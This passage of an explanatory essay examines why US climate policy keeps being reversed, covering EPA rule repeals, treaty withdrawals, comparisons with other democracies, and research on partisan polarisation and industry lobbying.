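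The act's supporters hoped the subsidies would be hard to repeal, since much of the money was going to factories in Republican districts. In 2025 some House Republicans from those districts asked their leaders to keep the credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the budget law that ended the credit for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar. Like the act, the budget law passed the Senate under the same procedure and on a casting vote. Credits for nuclear power and battery storage mostly survived, so the strategy did not fail completely.

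### Rules that the next president can undo

Congress has paid for climate research since the 1970s but has never directed an agency to limit greenhouse gases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). Presidents who wanted limits therefore had to find the authority in older laws. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed in its modern form in 1970 to address smog and soot.

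An agency can make a rule without a vote in Congress. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version with its reasons. The next administration can repeal the rule by the same steps if it can give reasons that a court will accept. Rules for heavy industry also tend to give companies many years to comply, so a new administration often takes office before the deadline.

The National Law Review (2026) describes three EPA rules meant to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. No existing plant had to meet a limit under any of them. President Barack Obama's EPA issued the first, the Clean Power Plan, in 2015. It relied largely on shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, before it had any effect. Donald Trump's first administration replaced it in 2019 with a much weaker rule, which an appeals court struck down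 in 2021. In 2022, the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Clean Power Plan had exceeded the agency's powers. It applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. Joe Biden's EPA issued a third rule in 2024, based on capturing carbon dioxide at the plant and burning gas alongside coal. Trump's second administration repealed most of it in September 2026.

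Emissions from American power plants fell anyway, and by 2019 they were about 32% below their 2005 level, a reduction the Clean Power Plan had aimed to reach by 2030. This happened mostly because gas and renewables had become cheaper than coal. Defeating a climate policy therefore does not always lead to higher emissions, and when a policy survives, it may get credit for reductions that market changes caused.

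The EPA based the September repeal largely on engineering and cost. It found that nobody had adequately demonstrated capturing 90% of a plant's carbon dioxide, that the cost was unreasonable, and that the pipelines and storage would not be ready by the 2032 deadline. Shore News Network's *New Jersey Sues Trump EPA Over Rollback of Power Plant Carbon Rules* reports that the agency puts the savings at about $310 billion.

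Some limits on new plants remain, but on the same day EPA proposed to repeal all of them, arguing that it has no authority over greenhouse gases from power plants. This is a much bigger step because of *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that told judges to find the best reading of a law themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one. If the courts agree with EPA's new reading, a future president could not simply change it back, as the National Law Review points out.

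Environmental groups challenged the partial repeal within hours of its publication. A New York-led coalition of "mostly Democratic states and municipalities" followed on 1 October (Setty, 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

### The repeal of the endangerment finding

For a while, American law contained something close to an automatic link between science and policy. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set emission standards for new vehicles if, in its administrator's judgment, they contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This judgment, called an endangerment finding, has two parts, that the pollution is dangerous and that the vehicles contribute to it. Once the administrator has found both, EPA must regulate.

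Nineteen organisations asked EPA in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act. The agency refused in 2003, Massachusetts and 11 other states joined the challenge, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. In December 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, relying on assessments by the IPCC, the US government's climate research programme and the National Research Council. Standards for cars followed in 2010 and for heavier vehicles in 2011, and later administrations tightened or loosened them. Opponents in Congress tried to overturn the finding but could not get the votes, because of the same gridlock that had blocked a climate law.

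The agency repealed the finding in February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for road vehicles. An EPA *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls this the largest deregulatory action in US history. As an alternative ground for repeal, the proposal of August 2025 had disputed the scientific assessments on which the finding rested. It drew on a report by five researchers whom the Energy Department had chosen for their doubts about mainstream climate science. The National Academies replied in September 2025 that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger.

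In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA dropped the scientific argument and relied mainly on legal ones. The agency says it does not rely on new findings about the climate or on the Energy Department's report. It now reads "air pollution" in the act as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, which excludes gases that mix through the whole atmosphere. It also argues that the major questions doctrine leaves climate policy to Congress.

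EPA calls its remaining ground futility. The agency estimated that if every car and truck in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the world would be 0.037°C cooler in 2100 than it would otherwise be. It considers this difference too small to matter, and therefore not a reasonable use of trillions of dollars. Cost is a secondary part of this argument, although EPA says it did not use its formal cost-benefit analysis for any of this.

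According to the futility argument, even if the climate models are right, one country's vehicles make too little difference to justify regulating them. By EPA's 2009 count, U.S. vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, more than any country except China, the United States, Russia and India. Twenty-five sources of that size would account for all the world's emissions, and the same argument could be made against regulating each one. This is a legal version of free-riding. It might still be a correct reading of the Clean Air Act, which Congress wrote without global problems in mind, but it is not a reason to avoid acting.

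Some scientists dispute that the repeal leaves the science alone. Carlos Javier Martinez of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told Truthout, in *Health Care Professionals, Scientists and Children Sue the EPA Over Recent Move*, that EPA could not make its legal claims "without fundamentally misreading the science". He has a point about how small the agency makes the contribution look. Still, EPA denied that a particular law covers emissions, which is different from denying that they warm the planet. It also stated that its administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 science. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was a "con job". His administration seems to have concluded, probably correctly, that judges would be harder to persuade of this than of a narrow reading of the statute.

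The repeal's direct effect on the climate is modest. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA estimates 8.3 billion tonnes of extra emissions between 2027 and 2055, or about seven weeks of the world's current emissions. In 2024, EPA claimed large net benefits for the vehicle standards. In 2026, it found net benefits from repealing them in three of its four scenarios, partly because it no longer put a dollar value on damage to the climate or on illness from air pollution.

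Seventeen health and environmental organisations filed the first lawsuit on the day the repeal appeared in the Federal Register, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Eighteen young people filed another, partly on constitutional grounds, and a trade association for electric transport followed two days later, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. States joined before the April deadline. Environmental groups then asked the court to wait 90 days before setting a timetable so that EPA could reconsider, E&E News reported in *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*. By mid-August the judges had not set a timetable for arguments on the substance, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on the climate-sceptic blog Watts Up With That? that complains about the delay and favours upholding the repeal. The repeal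 has been in force since April. On 5 October a panel refused to suspend it while the young people's case continues, Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*.

The government's new reading of the Clean Air Act may weaken its position in another case. Oil companies want the Supreme Court to stop Boulder, Colorado, from suing them for climate damage under state law. They argue, with the administration's support, that the act bars such suits. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that this argument may be harder to make because EPA also proposes that the act gives it no authority over greenhouse gases from power plants. EPA responds that it keeps the power to decide which pollutants are dangerous, even if it decides that greenhouse gases are not.

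### Leaving the treaties

American membership of the Paris Agreement has also depended on who is president. Obama joined without a Senate vote, Trump left, Biden rejoined, and Trump left again, with effect from 27 January 2026. In November 2026, 18 members of the House went to the UN climate talks in Türkiye to press for a return, though they have no power to bring it about (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026).

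In January 2026 Trump also ordered the US to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention and the IPCC, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump directs US withdrawal from 66 organisations, including UN Climate Convention*. The US is due to leave the convention in 2027. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the organisations wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty.

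Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse than leaving the Paris Agreement. The Senate approved the convention unanimously in 1992, and Obama and Biden relied on that vote to justify joining the Paris Agreement by signature alone, AP reported. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could rejoin the convention based on the 1992 vote. If not, rejoining would require the votes of 67 senators.

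### Other democracies with the same science

Every government that worked on the IPCC's summaries had the same findings. The next table gives approximate changes in greenhouse gas emissions from 1990 to 2023. The figures are based on national inventories, exclude forests and land use, and are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Economy | Total emissions | Emissions per person |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | −55% | −60% |
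| Sweden | −40% | −50% |
| European Union | −35% | −40% |
| United States | −5% | −30% |
| Canada | +15% | −20% |
| Australia | +20% | −25% |

The countries at the bottom look better in the right-hand column because their populations have grown by a third to a half. They became cleaner, but not fast enough to offset that growth. Australia looks better in its official totals because they include a large fall in land clearing. The European figures slightly overstate Europe's progress, since East German industry collapsed just after 1990 and some factories moved to Asia.

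Sweden began taxing carbon dioxide in January 1991, within months of the IPCC's first report. The tax started at 250 kronor a tonne, roughly €25, and is now above €100. Income tax cuts in the same reform, and a large discount soon given to manufacturers, made it easier to accept. Governments of the left and right kept it. Julius Andersson (2019), in *Carbon Taxes and CO2 Emissions*, compared Swedish transport with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no such tax. He found that emissions were almost 11% lower in an average year than they would otherwise have been. A reduction of about 6% came from the carbon tax, and the rest came from value added tax on fuel. Sweden had advantages, including electricity that already came almost entirely from hydroelectric and nuclear plants. Yet even Sweden has weakened some of its climate policy, and emissions rose in 2024 after a right-wing government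 reduced the amount of biofuel that suppliers must blend into petrol and diesel.

The European Union also has veto points, and it has its main climate policy because officials avoided one. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a carbon and energy tax, but tax measures need every member state to agree, and the proposal failed. An emissions market counts as environmental law, which needs only a large majority of states, so the EU adopted one in 2003 and opened it in 2005. It covered power stations and heavy industry, which produced about 40% of emissions at the time.

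The EU's carbon market barely worked for years because governments handed out too many permits. The price fell almost to zero in 2007 and was below €10 a tonne for much of the following decade. The EU kept the scheme but withdrew surplus permits and tightened the cap, and the price briefly passed €100 in 2023. Emissions from the plants it covers have fallen by about half since 2005, though cheap renewables and weak industrial demand also contributed to this fall. Officials had time to fix the market because the rules that had made it hard to create also made it hard to repeal.

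Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 legally required the government to cut emissions 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. Only five MPs opposed it. The act requires ministers to set five-year limits on emissions about twelve years ahead, and an independent committee reports on whether they are on course. Judges have twice ruled that a government's plans were too vague to comply with the act. A Conservative government raised the target to net zero in 2019, and Britain's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

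That agreement between the parties has now broken down. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the act if her party wins the next election, and Reform UK, a newer party further to the right, also opposes net zero. Britain has few veto points, so a government with a majority in the House of Commons could repeal the act within months. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who set the net-zero target, called Badenoch's promise a catastrophic mistake. Badenoch's case is mainly about energy bills and industry, and she does not deny that humans are warming the planet.

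In 2009 Australia's conservative Liberal Party agreed to support a Labor government's emissions trading bill, then replaced its leader with Tony Abbott over the issue, by 42 votes to 41, and helped defeat the bill. Labor later introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne, starting in July 2012. Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", won the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. Emissions from electricity fell while the price was in force and rose after it ended, although changes in hydroelectric output explain part of this.

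Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002, promising to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but did little to meet that target. When it announced its exit in December 2011, its emissions were far above the 1990 level, and ministers said that buying foreign credits to make up the difference would cost about C$14 billion. A Liberal government introduced a charge on fuels in 2019 and returned most of the money to households. The charge had reached C$80 a tonne when Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, set it to zero from April 2025. He was about to call an election, and he ended the charge because voters disliked it. He kept the separate carbon price for large industrial plants, which most Canadians never see on a bill.

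### What the differences imply

Britain more than halved its emissions while Australia's rose by a fifth, although both countries had the same IPCC reports. Agreement among scientists therefore cannot explain the difference between them, and it was not enough to produce policy. Sweden taxed carbon without strong agreement on attribution, so governments did not need that agreement to act.

Science still mattered. Nobody would have taxed carbon dioxide in 1991 if researchers had not predicted that it would warm the planet, and Britain's five-year limits come from scientific advice about how much it can emit. The consensus probably put the problem on every government's agenda and helped willing governments defend their policies, but it could not settle who would pay.

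Veto points explain part of the rest. They account well for the failures in Washington in 1993 and 2010, but not for what happened in Australia and Canada, where having few veto points made it fairly easy for governments to pass a carbon price and just as easy for their successors, or even their own party, to remove it. Climate laws seem to last where the main parties have accepted them, as in Sweden and, until recently, Britain.

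However, cross-party support may itself result from low costs. By 2008 Britain had closed nearly all its coal mines, for reasons unrelated to the climate, while Australia was one of the world's largest coal exporters. Canada and the United States also have powerful fossil fuel industries. Norway is a counterexample, since its economy depends heavily on oil and gas and it has taxed carbon since 1991, but its domestic emissions have fallen by only about a tenth since 1990. Six or seven countries are too few to separate the effects of institutions, parties and fossil fuel industries with any confidence.

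The countries that cut emissions most in the second table are all democracies, and so are those that cut least, so it would be a mistake to blame democracy as such. Governments that never face a competitive election have not done better. Saudi Arabia's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have more than tripled since 1990, although its rulers had the same IPCC reports. China's have risen nearly fivefold, but it was much poorer in 1990, so comparing it directly with Britain would be unfair, and it has since built more solar power than any other country.

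## Why did Americans split by party over climate science?

Congress used to pass environmental laws with large majorities from both parties. Guber (2017), in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, notes that only one House member and no senators voted against the Clean Air Act of 1970. In 1990 Congress extended the act to acid rain, with 89 votes in the Senate and a vote of 401 to 25 in the House. One of the 1990 bill's sponsors was Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma. In February 2015 Inhofe, by then chairman of the Senate's environment committee, threw a snowball on the Senate floor to cast doubt on reports that 2014 had been the warmest year on record.

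Democratic and Republican voters also moved apart. Since 1997 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table shows how many in each party said the effects had already begun.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 48% | 52% | 4 |
| 2001 | 49% | 61% | 12 |
| 2006 | 45% | 70% | 25 |
| 2008 | 42% | 76% | 34 |
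| 2010 | 29% | 70% | 41 |
| 2016 | 41% | 75% | 34 |
| 2021 | 29% | 82% | 53 |
| 2026 | 28% | 82% | 54 |

The figures up to 2016 come from *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016), those for 2021 from the environmental magazine Grist, and the latest from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026). The parties may have started out level, since *Climate-Change Views* (2008), by the sociologist Riley Dunlap, gives 47% for Republicans and 46% for Democrats in 1997.

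Democrats moved further than Republicans on this question, accounting for 30 of the 50 points by which the gap grew, although people usually describe the split as a story of Republican denial. Republicans moved more on the cause of warming. According to Gallup, the share of Republicans who blamed human activity fell from 52% in 2001 to 28% in 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 72% to 90%. Over the same years, the IPCC's wording on human influence went from "likely" to "unequivocal".

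The size of the gap depends on the question. In an autumn 2025 survey by Muhlenberg College, 52% of Republicans agreed that there was solid evidence of rising temperatures, which is a weaker claim than that the effects have begun. *Climate Insights 2020* (MacInnis and Krosnick, 2020), which reports on a different series of surveys, found that the parties' views differ but also converge in some unexpected ways. Gallup interviews only about 1,000 people each year, perhaps 300 from each party, so a change of five points in one year may be sampling error.

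People can also change party instead of changing their minds, which probably inflates the gap between the parties. The liberal news site ThinkProgress noticed that the share of Americans calling themselves Republican fell in the year after Donald Trump's first election. If those who left were the most worried about the climate, the remaining Republicans would look more sceptical even though nobody had changed their view. But switching parties alone would not have changed the national average, which rose from 48% to 61%.

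Politicians split before voters did. The League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, scores members of Congress by how often they vote for its position. Dunlap writes that Republicans scored only modestly below Democrats from 1970 until Republicans won the House in 1994, after which the gap became noticeable. By 2013 the party averages were more than 70 points apart, according to Guber. The League tends to choose contested votes, so the scores probably exaggerate the gap. Even so, it would be hard to find a set of recent climate votes on which the parties agreed.

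### When the gap opened

In the autumn of 1997, ahead of the Kyoto talks, President Clinton's government campaigned for a climate treaty while industry groups and conservatives campaigned against one. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser ran national surveys just before and just after this debate. *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate About Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000) reports that average opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. These surveys come about as close as any research on the subject to recording the start of the split.

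The gap then grew slowly, to 15 points in 2004. Al Gore, who had gone to Kyoto as Clinton's vice-president and lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush, became the country's best-known climate campaigner. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* opened in May 2006, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC in 2007. The film cannot have started the widening, because the gap had already reached 25 points in March 2006. It was 24 points a year later and 34 the year after that, and Gore's fame may have contributed to this later jump.

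In 2008 it briefly looked as though the parties might agree on climate again. The Republicans nominated John McCain, who had sponsored the 2003 cap-and-trade bill, so both candidates for president promised mandatory limits on emissions. That spring Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, said in a joint advertisement that they agreed on the need for action. Dunlap wondered at the time whether Republican voters would move towards their nominee's position, but the share of Republicans who said that warming had begun fell from 42% in 2008 to 29% in 2010.

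In those two years Barack Obama took office, the House passed a climate bill, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement against taxes and government spending, took hold among Republicans. The share of Republicans who thought that most scientists believed in global warming fell from 54% to 38%, according to Dunlap and colleagues, although the scientists had not changed their minds. In November 2009, someone published stolen emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Critics quoted them as proof of fraud, a charge that several inquiries later rejected. Democrats read the same news, but their figure fell by only seven points.

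Some of the fall was not partisan. Democrats also became less likely to think that warming had begun, from 76% in 2008 to 63% in 2011, probably because the recession gave people more urgent worries. By 2016 both parties were back near their 2008 levels. They then diverged again, with Republicans falling to 29% and Democrats rising to 82% by 2021.

### Following party leaders

Hardly anyone can check the physics of the atmosphere, so people rely on someone they trust. Political scientists call a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure an elite cue. Such a cue can draw people toward a position if it comes from their own party's leader, or push them away if it comes from the other party's.

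*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined many polls into one measure of American concern and examined what changed it from 2002 to 2010. Cues from political elites and the economy had the largest effects. News coverage also mattered, but the amount of coverage depended largely on what politicians did and the state of the economy. Scientific information had a minimal effect. *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) extended the analysis to 2013 and found that scientific information had no effect.

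The earlier study found that weather had no effect on public concern, while the later one found some effect, so the exact ranking of causes is somewhat uncertain. Both also explain the level of concern in the country as a whole, not why the parties diverged. Cues from leaders could raise concern among Democrats and lower it by the same amount among Republicans, leaving the national average unchanged.

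*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) examines the parties directly, comparing a record of climate scepticism built from nearly 200 polls with a computer analysis of news stories. Their summary for general readers, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* (Breakthrough Institute), reports that Democratic politicians at times appeared in more than half of all climate stories, while Republicans had fallen to under 10%. Between 90% and 100% of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans sent mixed messages. Under 20% cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, while over 40% opposed either the science or the policy in Obama's second term.

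Organised deniers, such as sceptical scientists and the groups that promoted them, appeared in no more than a quarter of articles. So ordinary Republicans who followed the news heard about climate change mostly from Democrats. In 2007 Gore alone appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories. Merkley and Stecula also found that Democratic messages tended to come before rises in Republican scepticism, and they conclude that Republicans were reacting against the Democrats who delivered them.

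To check, they ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science became more sceptical about it. This is better evidence of cause than the timing, because the climate bill could have increased both Democratic speeches and Republican scepticism in 2009. Democrats talk most about climate change when they are trying to pass a bill, which is also when its opponents work hardest.

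The Gallup polls only partly support the backlash theory. The share of Republicans who worried "a great deal" rose from 19% in 2006 to 24% in 2007, after Gore's film came out, whereas a backlash should have reduced it. However, more Republicans also said that the news exaggerated the problem. Another weakness of counting messages is that a listener may give one remark by a trusted commentator more weight than twenty by Gore. The news analysis covered newspapers and television but not talk radio, where Rush Limbaugh, whom Dunlap names among the early critics, had millions of conservative listeners.

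Republican leaders could probably have reduced public doubt about human-caused warming. A national survey experiment by the political scientist Michael Tesler (2018) suggested that Americans would be less sceptical about it if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. A growing consensus in Congress about evolution would not have reduced doubts about evolution. Many people reject evolution for religious reasons that they learned long before they cared about politics, whereas doubt about climate change seems to be less deeply held.

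### Protecting one's standing

A voter in a conservative town gains nothing by being right about carbon dioxide, since one person's opinion has no effect on the climate. But the voter may suffer socially for being the only person at church who agrees with Al Gore. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, uses the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to reason toward whatever conclusion keeps them in good standing with their group. On this theory, more knowledge won't close the partisan gap, because clever people are better at finding reasons for what they already want to believe.

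Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy on Perceived Climate Change Risks*, tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and on working with numbers, then asked them to rate the risk from climate change on a scale from 0 to 10. People with high scores were on average slightly less worried, the opposite of what would be expected if people dismissed the risk because they did not understand the science. Those who knew more science were a little more worried if they held egalitarian and communal values, but less worried if they favoured hierarchy and self-reliance. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among the people who knew the most science.

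Education has a similar effect in the Gallup data. Dunlap and colleagues found that from 2009 to 2016, 64% of Democrats without a college degree and 81% of those with one said that warming had begun. The figures for Republicans were 35% and 36%. Among Republicans who felt they understood the issue well, 20% blamed humans for warming, compared with 42% of other Republicans.

This pattern is real, but it has other possible explanations. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, argued that the beliefs of two people who both want the truth will still diverge if they trust different sources. Someone who believes that climate scientists exaggerate for grant money should discount what they publish. He may be wrong about the scientists without trying to protect his political identity or existing beliefs.

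In *Reasoning About Climate Change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) tested the central claim that thinking harder makes people more partisan. They asked people to judge arguments about global warming, and had some do so under time pressure or while memorising something else, to limit how much they could think. People who could think freely gave judgments that fitted better with what they already believed about the climate. Once the researchers allowed for those earlier beliefs, more thinking did not increase the effect of party. This counts against the strong version of Kahan's theory, in which people use reasoning to defend their own side.

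Educated people may also simply follow politics more closely and know better what their party thinks. Tesler found that the United States was the only country he compared where interest in politics went with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals. If that explanation is right, much of what Kahan measured was the effect of cues from political elites on the people who pay attention to them.

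Social pressure may still be important. In a statistical model by the econometrician Jan Magnus and his co-authors, it influences American climate opinion far more than the media do. The model even predicts that if everyone could get only right-wing news, concern in Democratic counties would rise slightly.

### Disliking the remedy

Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay thought that many Republicans objected mainly to what they would have to do about climate change, which they called solution aversion. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), they had people read a scientific forecast that temperatures would rise by 3.2°F this century. Each person also read about a proposed response, either government regulation, such as limits on emissions, or green technology sold on the free market. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much, compared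 with 55% of those who read about technology. The proposed response made no difference to Democrats' answers.

The proposed remedy for climate change has no logical bearing on whether the planet is warming, but people often hear "the planet is warming" as the start of an argument for a tax. Liberals also let the remedy affect how they see the problem when they dislike the remedy. In another of the experiments, supporters of gun control took violent break-ins less seriously when the suggested answer was looser gun laws.

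The samples were small by current standards, so the true effect may well be less than 33 points. Some of the Republicans may also have been protesting against regulation, since the survey gave them no other way to do so. Still, the theory fits the timing fairly well, because Republican belief fell most steeply when Congress was considering a law to cap emissions. It explains the whole split less well. Republicans disliked taxes and regulation just as much in 1990, when most of them voted to make power companies pay for cutting acid rain.

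In *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy*, Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) tested whether people's support for a climate policy depended on which party backed it. They described either a cap-and-trade system or a carbon tax that would return its revenue to the public, an idea that conservative economists tend to like, and randomly told respondents that either Democrats or Republicans in Congress supported it. Respondents in both parties liked each policy better when their own party backed it. Most of the Republicans in these surveys accepted that the climate was changing and that humans were at least partly responsible.

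Respondents also misjudged their own party, tending to think that other members would be more swayed by the label than they were themselves. A Republican senator who believes this about his voters has good reason to keep quiet about a carbon tax, even if many of them would accept one.

The experiment measured support for policies, not beliefs about the climate, which a party label may do less to change. It also used invented endorsements. Real endorsements have less predictable effects, as McCain found in 2008, because voters hear from many leaders at once and can choose which to follow.

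### Are conservatives sceptical everywhere?

Conservative thinking alone does not seem to make people reject climate science. *Relationships Among Conspiratorial Beliefs, Conservatism and Climate Scepticism Across Nations* (Hornsey, Harris and Fielding, 2018) reports a survey of 5,323 people in 25 countries. In about three quarters of the countries, there was no reliable link between conservative views and climate scepticism. The link was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in any other country surveyed.

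This does not prove that there was no relationship, because the survey had only about 210 people per country, too few to detect a weak one. *Political Ideology and Views About Climate Change in the European Union* (McCright, Dunlap and Marquart-Pyatt, 2016) used a much larger set of European surveys and found that people on the right were less convinced than people on the left in Western Europe, though not in the formerly communist countries. So conservatives in rich democracies do seem to lean towards scepticism. But the lean is slight in most places and very large in the United States, and conservatism cannot explain why American conservatives are so much more sceptical than conservatives elsewhere.

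Politicians are a likelier cause of the split. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister with a chemistry degree, called for a climate convention at the United Nations in 1989, and Angela Merkel, who later led Germany's Christian Democrats, chaired the first conference of the parties to that convention in 1995. British and German conservatives who worried about the climate therefore agreed with prominent politicians in their own parties. When the political scientist Sondre Båtstrand compared nine conservative parties, he found the Republicans to be an "anomaly". Guber quotes that description with approval and adds that 182 members of the Congress elected in 2014 had denied or questioned human-caused warming, all of them Republicans.

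Hornsey's team also noticed that the countries where conservatism did correlate with scepticism, such as Australia, Canada and Brazil, tended to have high emissions per person. Leaders and psychology alone don't easily explain this pattern. It suggests that conservatives become sceptical where cutting emissions would be expensive, and that someone in those countries has a reason to encourage their scepticism.

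General distrust of scientists does not explain how the American split began, either. About 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, according to a Pew Research Center survey covered in the Los Angeles Times article *The Earth keeps getting hotter, and Americans' trust in science is on a down trend* (2026). But that gap was far narrower before the 2020 pandemic, and by then the parties had disagreed about climate change for two decades. Distrust may well help sustain the split over climate now, as the title of *From Doubt to Distrust*, a preprint critical of the usual focus on industry propaganda, suggests.

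### Who led whom?

The order of events supports the view that voters followed leaders. Dunlap notes that from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, support for spending more to protect the environment was typically only about 10 percentage points higher among Democratic voters than among Republican voters. Members of Congress had begun to split by party by then. If Republican members had been following voters who already rejected climate science, those voters should have shown up in polls in 1997, but Gallup did not find them.

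Even so, McCain was the party's nominee and could not win his voters over on climate. Within two years he had stopped supporting cap-and-trade, while facing a primary challenger from the right. Gingrich later called his advertisement with Pelosi one of the dumbest things he had done in years. Neither man was leading Republican voters on the issue. Bob Inglis, a conservative Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and lost his primary run-off the next year by 71% to 29%. Other Republicans noticed his defeat, although climate was not the only thing his voters held against him. He had also voted for the bank bailout and against sending more troops to Iraq.

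Primary voters are few and unusually committed. In the Gallup data that Dunlap and colleagues analysed, 29% of conservative Republicans attributed warming mainly to humans in 2016, compared with 43% of all Republicans. A Republican politician who fears losing a primary therefore answers to a more sceptical group than the party as a whole. Dunlap and colleagues also point to donors, notably the brothers Charles and David Koch, whose fortune came largely from oil refining and who funded groups that pressed Republicans to oppose climate laws.

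Most likely, politicians and activists, some of them backed by industry money, turned against climate policy in the 1990s, and Republican voters who followed politics closely then either adopted the new position from their own side or reacted against hearing the old one so often from Democrats. By 2010 there were enough sceptics among primary voters to punish a Republican who broke with the new position, and after that politicians could truthfully say they were following their supporters. No study has tracked the same politicians, donors and voters throughout this period, so how much each group contributed is largely a matter of judgement.

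### Did the split matter?

The partisan split may have had little to do with the failure of climate policy. The Senate voted 95–0 against a Kyoto-style treaty in July 1997, when Republican and Democratic voters held nearly the same views. Four years earlier, a Democrat from an oil state had blocked the energy tax. A less partisan public would not have prevented these failures, because they happened when states had coal and oil to protect and the rules let a few senators stop a bill.

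The objection holds for the 1990s but weakens after that. The Senate already had its 60-vote rule in 1990, and coal states had a great deal to lose from the acid rain programme, yet 89 senators voted for it. A bill to cut carbon dioxide, a far bigger job, could not be expected to win 89 votes, but it needed only 60. By July 2010 Democrats held 59 seats, so with ten Republican votes Harry Reid could have reached 60 even if nine coal-state Democrats had voted no. Six Republicans had voted for McCain's bill in 2003. By 2010 the last Republican negotiating seriously, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, had walked out of the talks, and in 2022 no Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act.

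The split among voters made these votes safe. Merkley and Stecula point out that most members of Congress represent districts that one party reliably wins, and a Republican in such a district loses little by opposing climate laws that most of the country supports. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) found that in March 2026, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said the federal government was doing too little about climate change. That 31% is still a lot of people, but few of them choose candidates based on this issue. Only 6% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about warming, the lowest figure it has recorded.

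Polarization also explains the reversals better than veto points do. Veto points should have protected the Clean Power Plan, the vehicle standards and the tax credits once they were in place, but they did so poorly because one party had adopted all three without the other, mostly by routes that avoided the 60-vote rule. The other party could undo them the same way.

Party explains much less about why 44 House Democrats voted against the climate bill in 2009. They had the same leaders and heard the same speeches as their Democratic colleagues, and most Democratic voters by then believed that warming had begun. But many of the 44 represented districts that mined coal, refined oil or relied on cheap coal-fired electricity.

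## How did industries facing the costs block policy?

*Who Governs Climate Change?*, a study published by the Oxford Martin School, matched House members' votes on the 2009 climate bill with the locations of individual businesses. Members were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely if they had more clean-technology firms. The pattern held when the researchers used the shale boom, which brought fossil fuel business to some districts because of their geology. This suggests that local industry probably influenced the vote, rather than just being common in places that would have disliked the bill anyway.

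However, most Americans don't own or work in a coal mine, and the bill's sponsors expected the country as a whole to gain from it. It isn't obvious why the few who would lose should be able to block it.

### Few losers and many winners

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People in a large group often fail to act on a shared interest because each person gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. Small groups manage better because each member has more at stake and the others notice if one does nothing.

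Suppose a government proposes a pollution rule that is worth $50 to each of 300 million people, or $15 billion in total. The rule would cost twenty firms $500 million each, or $10 billion in total, so the country would be $5 billion better off with it.

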